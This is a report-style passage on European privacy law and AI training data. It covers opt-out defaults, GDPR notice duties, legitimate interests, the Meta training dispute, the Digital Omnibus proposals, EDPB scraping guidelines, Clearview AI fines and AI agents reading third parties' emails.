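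The exemptions companies grant support the inference that this is why they choose opt-out. Anthropic left business, government and education customers out of its 2025 change. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts Copilot's Business and Enterprise customers. Atlassian reserves the full opt-out for the customers who pay most. All three companies give weaker terms to individuals on cheap or free plans. They may expect the other customers to refuse, because those customers have lawyers and can take large contracts elsewhere. A more innocent explanation is that business data contains trade secrets and existing contracts may already forbid its reuse.

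Broad terms can let a company train AI on people's data without mentioning training. In 2026 Meta planned new terms for business accounts that would have let it use content from their websites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* that, after protests, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the use to advertising and business products. Removing "train" made a limited difference because "develop" and "improve" can easily include training. Legal experts warned that the new version still permitted broad scraping. Meta put the whole update on hold in early November.

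The satellite internet company Starlink, by contrast, named AI training explicitly. Duong (2026), in *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally*, notes that its January policy permits training on personal information for a list of purposes, including complying with the law in good faith. Customers can learn from this that training may happen, but not what any model will do.

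These texts are direct evidence that companies write broad terms, but they provide little evidence of intent. For example, after protests over its terms in 2024, Adobe replied that customers had misread a phrase about automation as permission for AI training, and it rewrote the text in clearer language. If that is true, lawyers who draft broadly out of habit had written a clause that alarmed customers about a use nobody at Adobe was planning.

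The explanation with the weakest support is that product teams act before lawyers have reviewed their plans. The OkCupid case seems to fit because executives arranged the transfer and Humor Rainbow employs no lawyers of its own, but another Match company gives it legal support, and the FTC doesn't allege that anyone bypassed that support. Calabrese (2026) reports in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI photo feature after social media backlash* that in July 2026 Meta automatically opted public Instagram profiles into a feature that used their photos as reference material for AI images, then removed it after three days. Meta looks hasty and clearly misjudged the public, but its lawyers may have approved the feature.

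The big changes to terms are evidence against this explanation. GitHub announced its new policy a month before it took effect. LinkedIn informed the Irish regulator in March 2025 of training that would begin in November, and supplied documents for a detailed review. Lawyers must have worked on both plans. Both companies deliberately chose to train by default, so earlier legal review would probably have improved the notices but not changed the default.

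## What must a company in Europe tell its own users before it uses their data for AI?

Before a company in Europe uses its users' data for AI, it must tell them what it plans to do with the data, why, on which legal basis and how they can refuse. The GDPR has no special rule for AI training, so these duties come from the articles that govern every use of personal data. Those articles can allow a company to train on users' data by default, as LinkedIn and OpenAI do, but not without telling them.

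Article 13 covers data that a company collects directly from people. Regulators count both what people type or upload and what a service observes about them, such as clicks and locations. Article 14 covers data obtained from other sources, such as by scraping.

### What the notice has to contain

When a company collects the data, it must give users its name and contact details. It must state every purpose and the legal basis for each, and if it relies on legitimate interests, it must say what they are. It must also name the recipients of the data, or at least the types of recipient, and disclose any transfer to countries outside the European Economic Area.

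The same article also requires the company to tell people how long it will keep their data. It must tell them that they can ask to see, correct, delete or move the data, object to its use, withdraw any consent they have given, and complain to a regulator. The company can leave out only what the person already knows.

Article 12 requires the notice to be concise, easy to find and in plain language, especially if it addresses children. This is difficult when the notice must also include two long lists of compulsory content, so the European regulators' 2018 guidelines on transparency recommend a layered notice. Its short first screen should give the purposes, the company's identity, people's rights and anything likely to surprise them, and link to the rest.

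The same guidelines warn against words such as "may", "might" and "some". One of their examples of bad wording is "We may use your personal data to develop new services", because readers can't tell which services the company means or how their data would help. AI companies' notices contain many such sentences. The terms that Meta planned for business accounts in 2026 had the same fault.

### New purposes

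Most disputes about AI training concern data that people provided years earlier for another purpose. Before using the data for a new purpose, the company must tell them what that purpose is and provide any relevant information listed in Article 13(2), under Article 13(3) of the GDPR. The regulators' guidelines say the company should send a message devoted to the change in a form that will reach people, such as an email or a pop-up. They call it insufficient and unfair to tell users to check the privacy notice regularly. Google's email about training on searches fits this advice poorly because its subject line didn't mention AI.

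The GDPR doesn't specify how many days in advance a company must tell its users about a new use of their data. Under the guidelines, the notice period should be reasonable, and longer if the new use is more intrusive or less expected.

Telling people about a new purpose doesn't make it lawful. Unless the company gets consent or a law provides for the new use, the new purpose must also be compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging this, including the link between the two purposes, the context in which people gave their data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect them. A dating site that announced it was giving members' photos to a face analysis company would have met its duty to inform them, but it would have had great difficulty showing that training face analysis is compatible with helping people find a partner.

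### Decisions made by AI

A company that lets a computer alone make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan, must also tell people in advance that it does this. Under Article 13(2)(f), it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for the same information later.

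The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

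The agency had invoked trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't replace that weighing with a rule that always protects the secret.

The ruling interprets the right to ask for an explanation later, but the rule on advance notice uses the same wording. A company can presumably describe only its general method beforehand, for example that missed payments lower a score, and has to explain an individual result on request. None of this applies to training itself, because training a model doesn't involve deciding anything about a particular user. A bank that trains a model on customers' payments must give them the ordinary notice at that point, but has to explain the logic only when it starts using the model to refuse loans.

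### Consent, and why developers avoid it

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, made by a statement or a clear action. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. The training switch on Anthropic's 2025 screen was on by default, so it would fail for the same reason. A company that uses such a switch in Europe needs another legal basis.

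Article 7 adds further conditions:

- The company must be able to prove that the person agreed.
- If it asks for consent within a longer text, the request must stand out from the rest.
- People must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, and must learn of this right before they agree.
- Consent may not be free if the company makes a service depend on agreement to a use of data that the service doesn't need.

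A chatbot company that wanted to rely on consent would therefore have to ask each user a separate question about training, accept a refusal without cutting off the service, and keep a record of the answer. Many users would ignore the question, and their silence would count as a refusal. If a user later withdrew consent, that wouldn't make past training unlawful, but the company would have to stop using its stored copies of the user's data for new training. Removing what a finished model has already learned from the data may not be feasible. A user also can't consent for other people in the data, such as Claire.

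A company can't easily rely on its contract with users instead of consent. OpenAI needs to process a question to answer it, but it doesn't need to train its next model on that question. That leaves legitimate interests, which developers prefer mainly because they can start without anyone's agreement and keep the data of everyone who doesn't object. Notices also matter most under this basis, because if a user misses the notice, the company never has to ask for their agreement.

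### What notice must achieve under legitimate interests

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, answered a question from Ireland's Data Protection Commission about how this basis applies to AI models. Its Opinion 28/2024 accepts that developers can rely on legitimate interests, but leaves each case to the regulators and requires three steps.

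The developer must first name an interest that is lawful, clear and real, such as building a chatbot that helps users or a system that detects fraud. Then it must show that it needs the personal data and couldn't reach the same goal less intrusively. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the interests of the people whose data it would use.

Users' reasonable expectations count in this last step. The EDPB's factors include whether the data was public, where it came from, what relationship people have with the company, what kind of service it offers and what the model might later do. Someone who posts a restaurant review under their own name expects strangers to read it, but wouldn't expect strangers to see holiday pictures stored in a private folder.

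The opinion also states that people are less likely to expect the training if the company says nothing about it, but that the company can't assume they expect it just because it has met all its transparency duties. A paragraph in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to show that they do. This seems right, because otherwise a company could make any use of data "expected" by announcing it.

If people wouldn't expect the training, the developer can still improve the balance with safeguards. The EDPB's suggestions include replacing identifying details, leaving a reasonable time between collection and training, and letting people opt out beforehand without giving a reason. The EDPB also suggests going beyond the compulsory notice, for example with email or media campaigns.

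However, a company can use this basis only if it gives notice. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a French rail company that made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". It held that a company can't rely on a legitimate interest unless it told customers about that interest when it collected their data. A developer therefore can't cite a legitimate interest for the first time after a complaint.

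The notice must also tell people about their right to object. Under Article 21, they can object to a use based on legitimate interests for reasons arising from their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 21(4) requires the company to bring this right explicitly to their attention, separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. A sentence in the middle of a long policy doesn't meet this requirement. An objection to AI training is of little use once the training has started.

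### An example: the photo app

Suppose a photo storage app has kept its users' pictures since 2019. Its privacy notice mentions storage, backup and sharing. The company now wants to train a model on the pictures so that users can find them by typing "dog" or "beach", and it hopes to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis.

The company first has to check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. If users gave it their data for storage, using that data for search within the app is fairly close to the original purpose. Using it for a model that the company sells to advertisers would be much further away and would probably need consent. If the new purpose is compatible, the company can write to its users about it.

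| What users need to know | The app's answer | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The new purpose | Training a model that recognises objects and places, for searching photos | Email and full-screen message in the app |
| Which photos | All photos stored since 2019, except locked albums | Email and full-screen message |
| How to object | One switch, without giving a reason | Email and full-screen message, set apart from the rest; also in the settings |
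| Legal basis and interest | Legitimate interests, namely building a search function that works | One sentence in the email, details in the privacy notice |
| Who else receives the photos | A cloud company that may not use them for itself | Short mention in the email, name in the privacy notice |
| How long | Training copies for 12 months; the model keeps what it has learned | Email and privacy notice |
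| Other rights, complaints and contact | Access, correction, deletion; the regulator's address | Privacy notice, linked from the email |

Article 13 doesn't require a list of the types of data, presumably because people know what they handed over. But after seven years users may not remember, and without the list in the second row they couldn't judge the purpose. Article 13(3) doesn't expressly require the company to repeat the legal basis, but users need to know it to understand why they can object.

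The company could send the email in mid-January, show the message to everyone who opens the app over the following weeks, send a reminder, and begin training on March 1. The switch has to work from the first day. Users who haven't opened the app for years will see only the email, so it must make sense without the app. The worst option would be to change the privacy notice on the website and wait for people to find it.

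The wording could look like this:

| Vague | Adequate |
|---|---|
| "We may use your content to improve our services and develop new technologies." | "From March 1 we will use the photos in your account to train software that recognises objects and places, unless you switch this off here." |

The vague sentence would be true of almost any use of the photos, and even if the company didn't use them at all. Users who read the specific sentence learn when the training begins, what it is for and how to opt out.

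Even with this message, the company might lose. The photos are private, and people who pay for storage have little reason to expect the company to train software on them. Some pictures will show a hospital bed or a religious ceremony, and Article 9 forbids using data that reveals health or religion unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. If the model identified people by their faces, an opt-out would almost certainly not be enough. The photos also show friends and strangers who never installed the app and won't get the email. Asking for consent would be safer, but it would make the training set much smaller.

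### Meta's notice to its European users

Meta tried combining notice with an opt-out on a much larger scale in the summer of 2024, when it told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train AI on their public posts. It postponed the plan that June after complaints from the Austrian privacy group noyb and a request from the Irish regulator.

On April 14, 2025, Meta announced a second attempt to train AI on European users' data. It planned to use adults' public posts and comments, and people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. It excluded private messages with friends and family and the accounts of under-18s. Meta notified users in its apps and by email, explaining what data it would use and why, and linking to an objection form. Users didn't have to give a reason for objecting, and Meta promised to honour objections it had received the year before. Training was to start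 on May 27, so a user who read the first message had about six weeks to respond.

After recommendations from the Irish regulator, Meta rewrote its notices, simplified the opt-out form and gave people more time. But if someone who had objected appeared in a friend's public photo or comment, Meta could still train on it unless the friend had objected too.

The consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it began. The court refused on May 23, 2025, finding after a summary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It considered developing AI a legitimate aim and found that Meta had no equally effective alternative, because training needs very large amounts of data that a company can't fully anonymise. In weighing the interests, the court gave weight to the fact that the posts were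 public and search engines could find them anyway. Meta had also removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, informed its users, and let them either object or make their posts private.

The court accepted that people who had posted before Meta's first announcement in 2024 might not have expected AI training, but it found that other factors outweighed this. The posts also contained sensitive information about third parties. In the court's view, the ban in Article 9 takes effect for such data only when the person concerned asks for its removal, but someone who doesn't know about a post is unlikely to ask.

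The court also rejected the argument that Meta had broken the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, by combining data from its services. In the court's view, putting Facebook and Instagram data into one training set didn't link the data to individual users in the way the act forbids. Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped an urgent procedure against Meta after the ruling.

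The decision is good evidence that notice and an easy opt-out can be enough for public posts. It supports training on private material, such as the photos in the example, much less strongly, because the court relied heavily on the posts being public. Because the decision was urgent, the judges also didn't examine the facts as fully as they would in ordinary proceedings. Their reasoning also depends on users having the opportunity to object, but a user who never opened Meta's email had little practical chance to use that legal right.

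### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is negotiating changes to several of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes its two parts. The amendments to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but those to the GDPR are still a proposal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its position on the GDPR proposal on October 21, 2026.

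The governments changed course on AI training within six months. The Commission wanted a new Article 88c confirming that companies can develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. In April the Council rejected the idea in its draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Denmark then complained, in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), that without the article it saw hardly any real simplification for AI. According to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the industry association AAVIT, the Council was due to agree in late June but postponed the matter after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. By September a leaked draft included the article again, numbered 88bis.

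*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes in detail the version the Council approved. Under that version, companies could use personal data to develop and operate AI systems and models on the basis of a legitimate interest under the GDPR's existing Article 6(1)(f). Because the new article refers to that provision, companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all use of personal data for AI, whatever the legal basis.

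Sensitive data would get a narrower exception, covering only data in a training set that the company hadn't set out to collect. A developer that found Claire's diagnosis among its data would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the diagnosis out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The Council's version gives users a weaker right to object than the Commission's. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes the original proposal as including an unconditional right to object, along with duties to limit the data and be transparent. With an unconditional right, users of the photo app could refuse without giving a reason. Under Article 21, they must have reasons arising from their own situation, and the company can try to override their objection. Meta and the imaginary photo app both offer more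 than Article 21 requires, but another company wouldn't have to unless it needed the opt-out to pass the balancing test.

#### The duty to inform

The changes to the duty to inform are more modest. A company can now leave out information that a person already has. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission would extend this exemption to information the person "already reasonably possesses". The change is aimed at simple relationships, such as that between a plumber and the customers whose addresses the plumber keeps. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council also wants to ease the duty in some "low risk" situations.

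Neither idea should excuse a company that wants to train AI on old photos. Users can't already know about a plan nobody has told them about, and training on millions of private pictures is hard to describe as low risk. But a company might use the word "reasonably" to argue that its users must have read about its AI plans in the news.

Two other changes could reduce what people learn. The Council wants to make it easier to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. The Austrian phone customer used the right of access to learn about her credit assessment, so a broad reading of "excessive" could hurt people in her position. The Council would also add a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Cornelißen explains that such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. A developer that bought such data for training would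 then presumably not have to notify those people, though the seller still would.

#### The case for the change

In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, who argues that the package will "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Rijo cites the Commission's estimate that businesses would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It is hard to tell from that figure how much they would save on AI training, because the package also covers cookies, security incidents and much else.

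A better argument for Article 88bis is that it would add some legal certainty. Cornelißen notes that AI companies already rely on legitimate interests but that this has been disputed. Opinion 28/2024 accepts legitimate interests only case by case, and the Cologne ruling came from one regional court in urgent proceedings. A small developer without Meta's legal resources may well hesitate to build a product on that basis. However, Article 88bis would remove only the doubt about whether AI can be a legitimate interest. The developer would still have to pass the balancing test, where most of the uncertainty lies.

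#### The objections

The harshest criticism comes from noyb's *AI* (2026), where the group's founder, Max Schrems, calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that the change would automatically make it lawful to use personal data "in the context of AI", even if people entered the data decades ago or were never customers. It says the references to Article 21 and to Article 24, on companies' general duty to comply, add nothing because both articles apply anyway. It also objects that the EU chose a fast procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights, and expects the benefits to go to large American firms that already hold the most data.

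noyb is largely right about the safeguards, since Article 21 already covers any data use based on legitimate interests. "Automatically lawful" goes too far if the balancing test remains, as Cornelißen says it does. The GDPR's introduction already mentions direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest, and companies must still weigh that interest against people's rights.

The more convincing worry is that the new article would influence the outcome of the weighing. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, warned in March of a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), by the European teachers' unions in ETUCE, makes the same point for schools. The unions fear that education companies will train AI on records of pupils' special needs or behaviour, and complain that the leaked September draft dropped the Commission's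 exclusion for children. The GDPR's existing balancing test gives children's interests special weight, but the unions consider this too vague to protect pupils equally in every country.

How much would change for users therefore depends on how courts read Article 88bis. A judge who thought it only clarified existing law would decide the photo app's case as before, while one who took it as a sign that lawmakers value AI development highly might let the company train on private photos after a good notice. The company would have to send the notice either way.

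#### What has to happen next

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). This was not simply a vote for privacy. Rudl reports that one German complaint was that the Commission hadn't first assessed the likely effects of the proposed change to the cookie rules. Germany had also asked earlier for deeper cuts to people's rights to get information from AI companies and have false data corrected, according to noyb's *KI* (2026).

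The European Parliament still has to agree on its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Its committees may be less willing to loosen the rules, since their joint draft report from June largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Once Parliament has a position, it will negotiate a common text with the Council and the Commission, and Parliament and the Council must both adopt that text. According to a June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), heads of government wanted all such packages agreed by the end of 2026, but the data part will miss that deadline if Parliament keeps to its timetable. Until a new law takes effect, companies must follow the current GDPR.

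## Must people be told when they never dealt with the company?

Article 14 of the GDPR usually requires a company that gets people's data from somewhere else to inform them within a month, even if they have never heard of the company. There is a large exception when telling each person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must then make the information public instead, usually on its own website, where hardly any of the people concerned will see it.

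Besides people whose posts and photos developers scrape, the article covers bystanders such as Claire, whose brother typed her diagnosis into a chatbot.

### What Article 14 requires

The notice contains nearly everything a company must tell its own users. The company must also say what kinds of data it has, since the person didn't supply them, and where the data came from, including whether the source was public.

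The one-month limit runs from the day the company obtains the data. A developer that scrapes a forum in January and starts training in June would have to inform people by February. If the company contacts the person or passes the data to someone else within that month, it must inform the person by then.

Article 14(5)(b) exempts a company from informing people when doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that relies on this exception must still protect people's rights and interests by other means, of which publishing the information is only one.

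An older Polish case concerned this exception. Bisnode, which sells business information, had taken the details of several million self-employed people from public registers. It emailed the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had. For the rest, it put a notice on its website, arguing that letters would cost too much. In 2019 the Polish regulator fined it about €220,000 because it had postal addresses or phone numbers it could have used to contact the others. A court later annulled the fine but agreed that Bisnode should have informed the people who were still in business.

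More than 12,000 of the people who got the email, or about 13%, objected to the use of their data. The millions who got only the website notice had the same right to object, but few of them can have known that their data was being used.

### What regulators expect of developers who scrape

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply these rules to training data. They cover private companies that scrape other organisations' websites, hire someone to do it, or reuse a dataset someone else scraped.

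The guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB adopted them for consultation on July 7, 2026, took comments until October 30, and in mid-November still listed only version 1.0 on its consultation page. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), doesn't expect a final version before the end of the year, and it could take much longer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interests in general, took 25 months to get from draft to final text. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, thinks major changes to the scraping guidelines are unlikely. The final version won't be binding law, but the regulators who sit on the EDPB also enforce the GDPR.

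#### When a developer can skip individual notice

A developer can't treat the exception as routine. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), the developer has to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on those it leaves uninformed. It considers how many people are in the data, how old the data is and what safeguards are in place. It must do this for each dataset, as Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* stresses, but not for every post.

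In one EDPB example, a developer collects twenty years of material from social media and forums, without direct identifiers. Informing everyone would be disproportionate because there are so many people, much of the data is old, and the developer has no direct way to reach them. In another, a company fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model on two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people. The data includes their full names and email addresses, so the company should write to each of them.

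The examples don't cover the hardest case, a huge, recent dataset full of names and contact details. Counting people also has the awkward effect of giving a developer that scrapes data about ten million strangers a better excuse for not informing them than a developer that scrapes data about ten thousand.

Lawyers don't fully agree on how wide the exception is. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a critique from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reads the draft as reserving it essentially for archiving, research and statistics. On that reading, commercial AI training would hardly ever qualify. This is hard to reconcile with the forum example, or with the EDPB's own summary, where it accepts that developers might not have to inform people individually. Article 14 also introduces those three purposes with the words "in particular", which suggests they are examples.

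#### What the public notice must contain

A developer that uses the exception must always publish a notice. The draft asks for much more than a sentence about "publicly available sources". Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* (2026) and Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* (2026) describe the main contents:

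- the kinds of data, the purposes and the legal basis;
- as complete a list of sources as possible, ideally a searchable list of web addresses with the dates of collection;
- the types of source missing from the list, and why;
- the characteristics of the crawlers, the programs that collect the pages;
- a way for people to exercise their rights that actually works.

If the developer got the dataset from someone else, it should also link to the original scraper's website and explain how that company collected the data.

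A searchable list would help anyone who suspects that a developer has their data. A woman who once wrote about her divorce on a forum could check whether the forum is listed. She would still have to think to look, and to search separately for every developer. The list would help Claire even less, because she may not know which websites mention her.

### The developers' reply

Developers answer that individual notice is unworkable at the scale of the web. A crawler starts with a short list of web addresses and follows links from page to page, so its operator doesn't know in advance whose data it will collect. Afterwards the operator may have billions of sentences, few of them with contact details. To notify everyone, it would have to work out who wrote or appears in each text and then find their contact details, which would create a far more intrusive database than the one it started with.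 Under Article 11 of the GDPR, companies don't have to collect extra data to identify people just to comply with the regulation.

The argument that developers can't inform people is right about large crawls, and the EDPB largely accepts it. But it doesn't cover smaller datasets that contain email addresses, and much of the difficulty comes from the developer's decision to crawl without limits. Even when a developer can't inform people, whether it may use their data still depends on the legal basis.

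EPIC, an American privacy group, drew the opposite conclusion from the developers and urged the EDPB, in its response to the consultation, to state that companies can almost never lawfully scrape the web for AI training. It also complained that the draft leaves out data brokers who scrape first and find buyers later. That is a serious gap, because a broker may be the only company in the chain that accessed the original website. The GDPR still applies to brokers, but the draft's specific advice on what to do before scraping doesn't cover them.

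### Limits on use and the chance to object

Since a public notice reaches almost nobody, people need protection that doesn't depend on reading it. Under the draft, most of this comes from the balancing test for legitimate interests, the legal basis on which developers who scrape usually rely. The EDPB lists measures that count in the developer's favour, as it did in Opinion 28/2024:

- leaving out sensitive kinds of data and sites used mainly by children;
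- collecting only pages that anyone can open without logging in;
- setting time limits on the data it collects;
- deleting personal data early or replacing identifying details;
- preventing the model from memorising and repeating its training data;
- publishing the list of sources and letting people opt out.

Most of these safeguards protect people who never learn about the scraping. In one EDPB example, a company that builds a voice generator from public recordings, with nothing to protect the data or prevent unlawful reuse, can't rely on legitimate interests. In another, a developer of a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people clearly made public, leaves out copyrighted content, guards against memorisation and discloses its sources. Probably not many of today's large models would meet all of those conditions.

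People's expectations count too. People who post on a platform can reasonably expect scraping if the platform is open to everyone and tells them that others may scrape their posts, but not if it blocks scrapers and rules out AI training. However, someone who appears in a friend's post never accepted the platform's terms and may not know that the post exists.

The draft also tells developers to avoid sites whose owners object through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* questions how well a file written for robots can represent a person's wishes. Zyte sells scraping tools, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point is fair because a website's owner writes the file and may welcome crawlers that the site's members would refuse. The EDPB at least agrees that the absence of such a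 file doesn't amount to anyone's consent.

#### Why objections come too late

An objection works best before collection, because a developer can't easily remove personal data from a trained model. Reed Smith reports that the EDPB considers it good practice to let people opt out before scraping begins. But to opt out, a person has to know about the developer and identify herself. Claire would have to give the developer her name, and probably further details to distinguish her from other people with that name. A shared opt-out register would at least spare people from writing to dozens of companies.

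The same problem affects health data and other information covered by the ban in Article 9. For sensitive data that a scraper collects unintentionally, the EDPB draws on a 2019 ruling about search engines. The Court of Justice held in that case that the ban binds an operator only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A developer could benefit from similar reasoning if it filters out sensitive data before collection, deletes what it later finds and keeps the rest out of the model's answers.

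Privacy World objects that a search engine can remove a result for one person on request, whereas a developer can only stop the model from showing what it has learned. That is a good reason to doubt the comparison between the two. The court could be lenient with search engines because a person who discovered the harm could get it undone.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, built a face recognition database from photos of people who had no dealings with it. Its software copies photos from social networks and other public websites, converts each face into numbers describing its features, and stores these with a link to the source. A police officer can upload a picture of an unknown person and get back photos of matching faces, with links that often lead to a name.

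Clearview didn't notify the people in the photos. Most of the public first heard of Clearview in January 2020, when The New York Times reported that the company had collected about three billion images. By June 2026, Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* gave a figure of 60 billion faces.

European regulators found that Clearview had no legal basis for the database. The Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators also found that it had failed to inform people properly. People who suspected they were in the database had trouble finding out. According to the French regulator, Clearview let people request their data only twice a year, limited its answers to data from the previous 12 months, and answered some people only after repeated requests. The Dutch regulator found that Clearview didn't cooperate with access requests.

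| Regulator | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the earlier order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The penalties in the EU total almost €96 million, and Clearview doesn't appear to have paid any of it. The company denies that the GDPR applies to it, and because it has no office in the EU, regulators have little they can seize. The OECD's *Clearview AI Faces Criminal Complaint in Europe for Illegal Facial Recognition Practices* summarises the next attempt, a criminal complaint that noyb filed in Austria in October 2025. The group hoped that the threat of personal punishment would influence Clearview's executives more than fines had.

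Clearview appealed its British fine, and a tribunal cancelled it in 2023 because the company served foreign police forces. A higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British data protection law did apply. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the next hearing was set for October 19–21, 2026. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview argued that the law doesn't reach it abroad because it doesn't monitor anyone's behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business. The concern about deletion may well be sincere, because a photo seldom shows where a person lives, so it would be hard to delete only British residents' faces.

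In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a settlement that would have given people in the United States a share in Clearview's future value instead of cash. The judges said a representative of the nationwide group should have agreed to it first, and called that group's benefits comparatively "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

A better notice would have given people a chance to object before a newspaper discovered Clearview, though it wouldn't have made the company's database lawful.

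### AI agents that read other people's messages

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as finding an invoice or answering an invitation. If the user connects it to an email account, it can read emails that other people wrote.

Suppose Claire emails her brother to ask for a lift to her neurology clinic, and his agent reads the message to add the trip to his calendar. The company that runs the agent now has her email address, so it can't argue, as a scraper can, that it has no way to reach her. But any notice would arrive after the agent had read her email, and notifying everyone who writes to her brother would create another privacy problem by revealing that he uses an agent.

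The Irish Data Protection Commission addressed this situation in a statement on December 4, 2026. Several global technology companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extract from private messages. After discussions with the regulator, they committed not to train on private communications. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* notes that the statement doesn't name the companies.

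The regulator calls such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and says that it doesn't comply with the GDPR, but doesn't cite an article. The balancing test is the most likely obstacle, because people who write a private email don't expect a technology company to train on it. Consent wouldn't solve this, since the owner of an inbox can't consent for everyone who writes to them. Many messages also mention health or other sensitive matters. The regulator told the companies that they may train on such data only in full compliance with the GDPR, and several have committed not to train on it. Talks on this and other issues continue.

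According to the statement, correspondents probably don't know that an agent is involved or may process their data. The statement also includes a reminder that people can opt out of AI training and advice to read the companies' policies. That advice is useful to Claire's brother, who has an account and a settings page. Claire has neither, so the companies' commitment, which doesn't require her to know about the agent, protects her much better than a notice could.

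The commitment isn't a formal decision and doesn't bind other companies, and outsiders can't easily check whether unnamed companies are keeping it. It also covers only training, so an agent can still read Claire's email to do its work. Other authorities are only starting to deal with this kind of access. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, the British regulator asked for evidence about agents in October. Rijo's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) reports that the Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted privacy guidelines that cover agents and planned to adopt them in November.

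The commitment also doesn't appear to cover what users type into a chatbot. The companies have promised not to train on Claire's diagnosis if an agent finds it in her email, but if her brother types it into ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on it unless he has turned off training in his settings.

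## What do AI laws add to the duties in privacy law?

AI laws mainly add a duty to tell people that an AI system is in use. They mostly leave it to privacy law to govern what happens to personal data. The EU's AI Act also makes developers publish a general summary of their training data, and it will require banks, employers and others to tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them. That last requirement is probably the most useful addition for individuals, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it until December 2027.

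The act divides its duties between providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use one in their work. A company can be both. If a retailer retrains a chatbot it has bought and offers it under its own name, it becomes a provider too, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

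### Telling people that AI is in use

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that it applies even to products the act doesn't class as high-risk.

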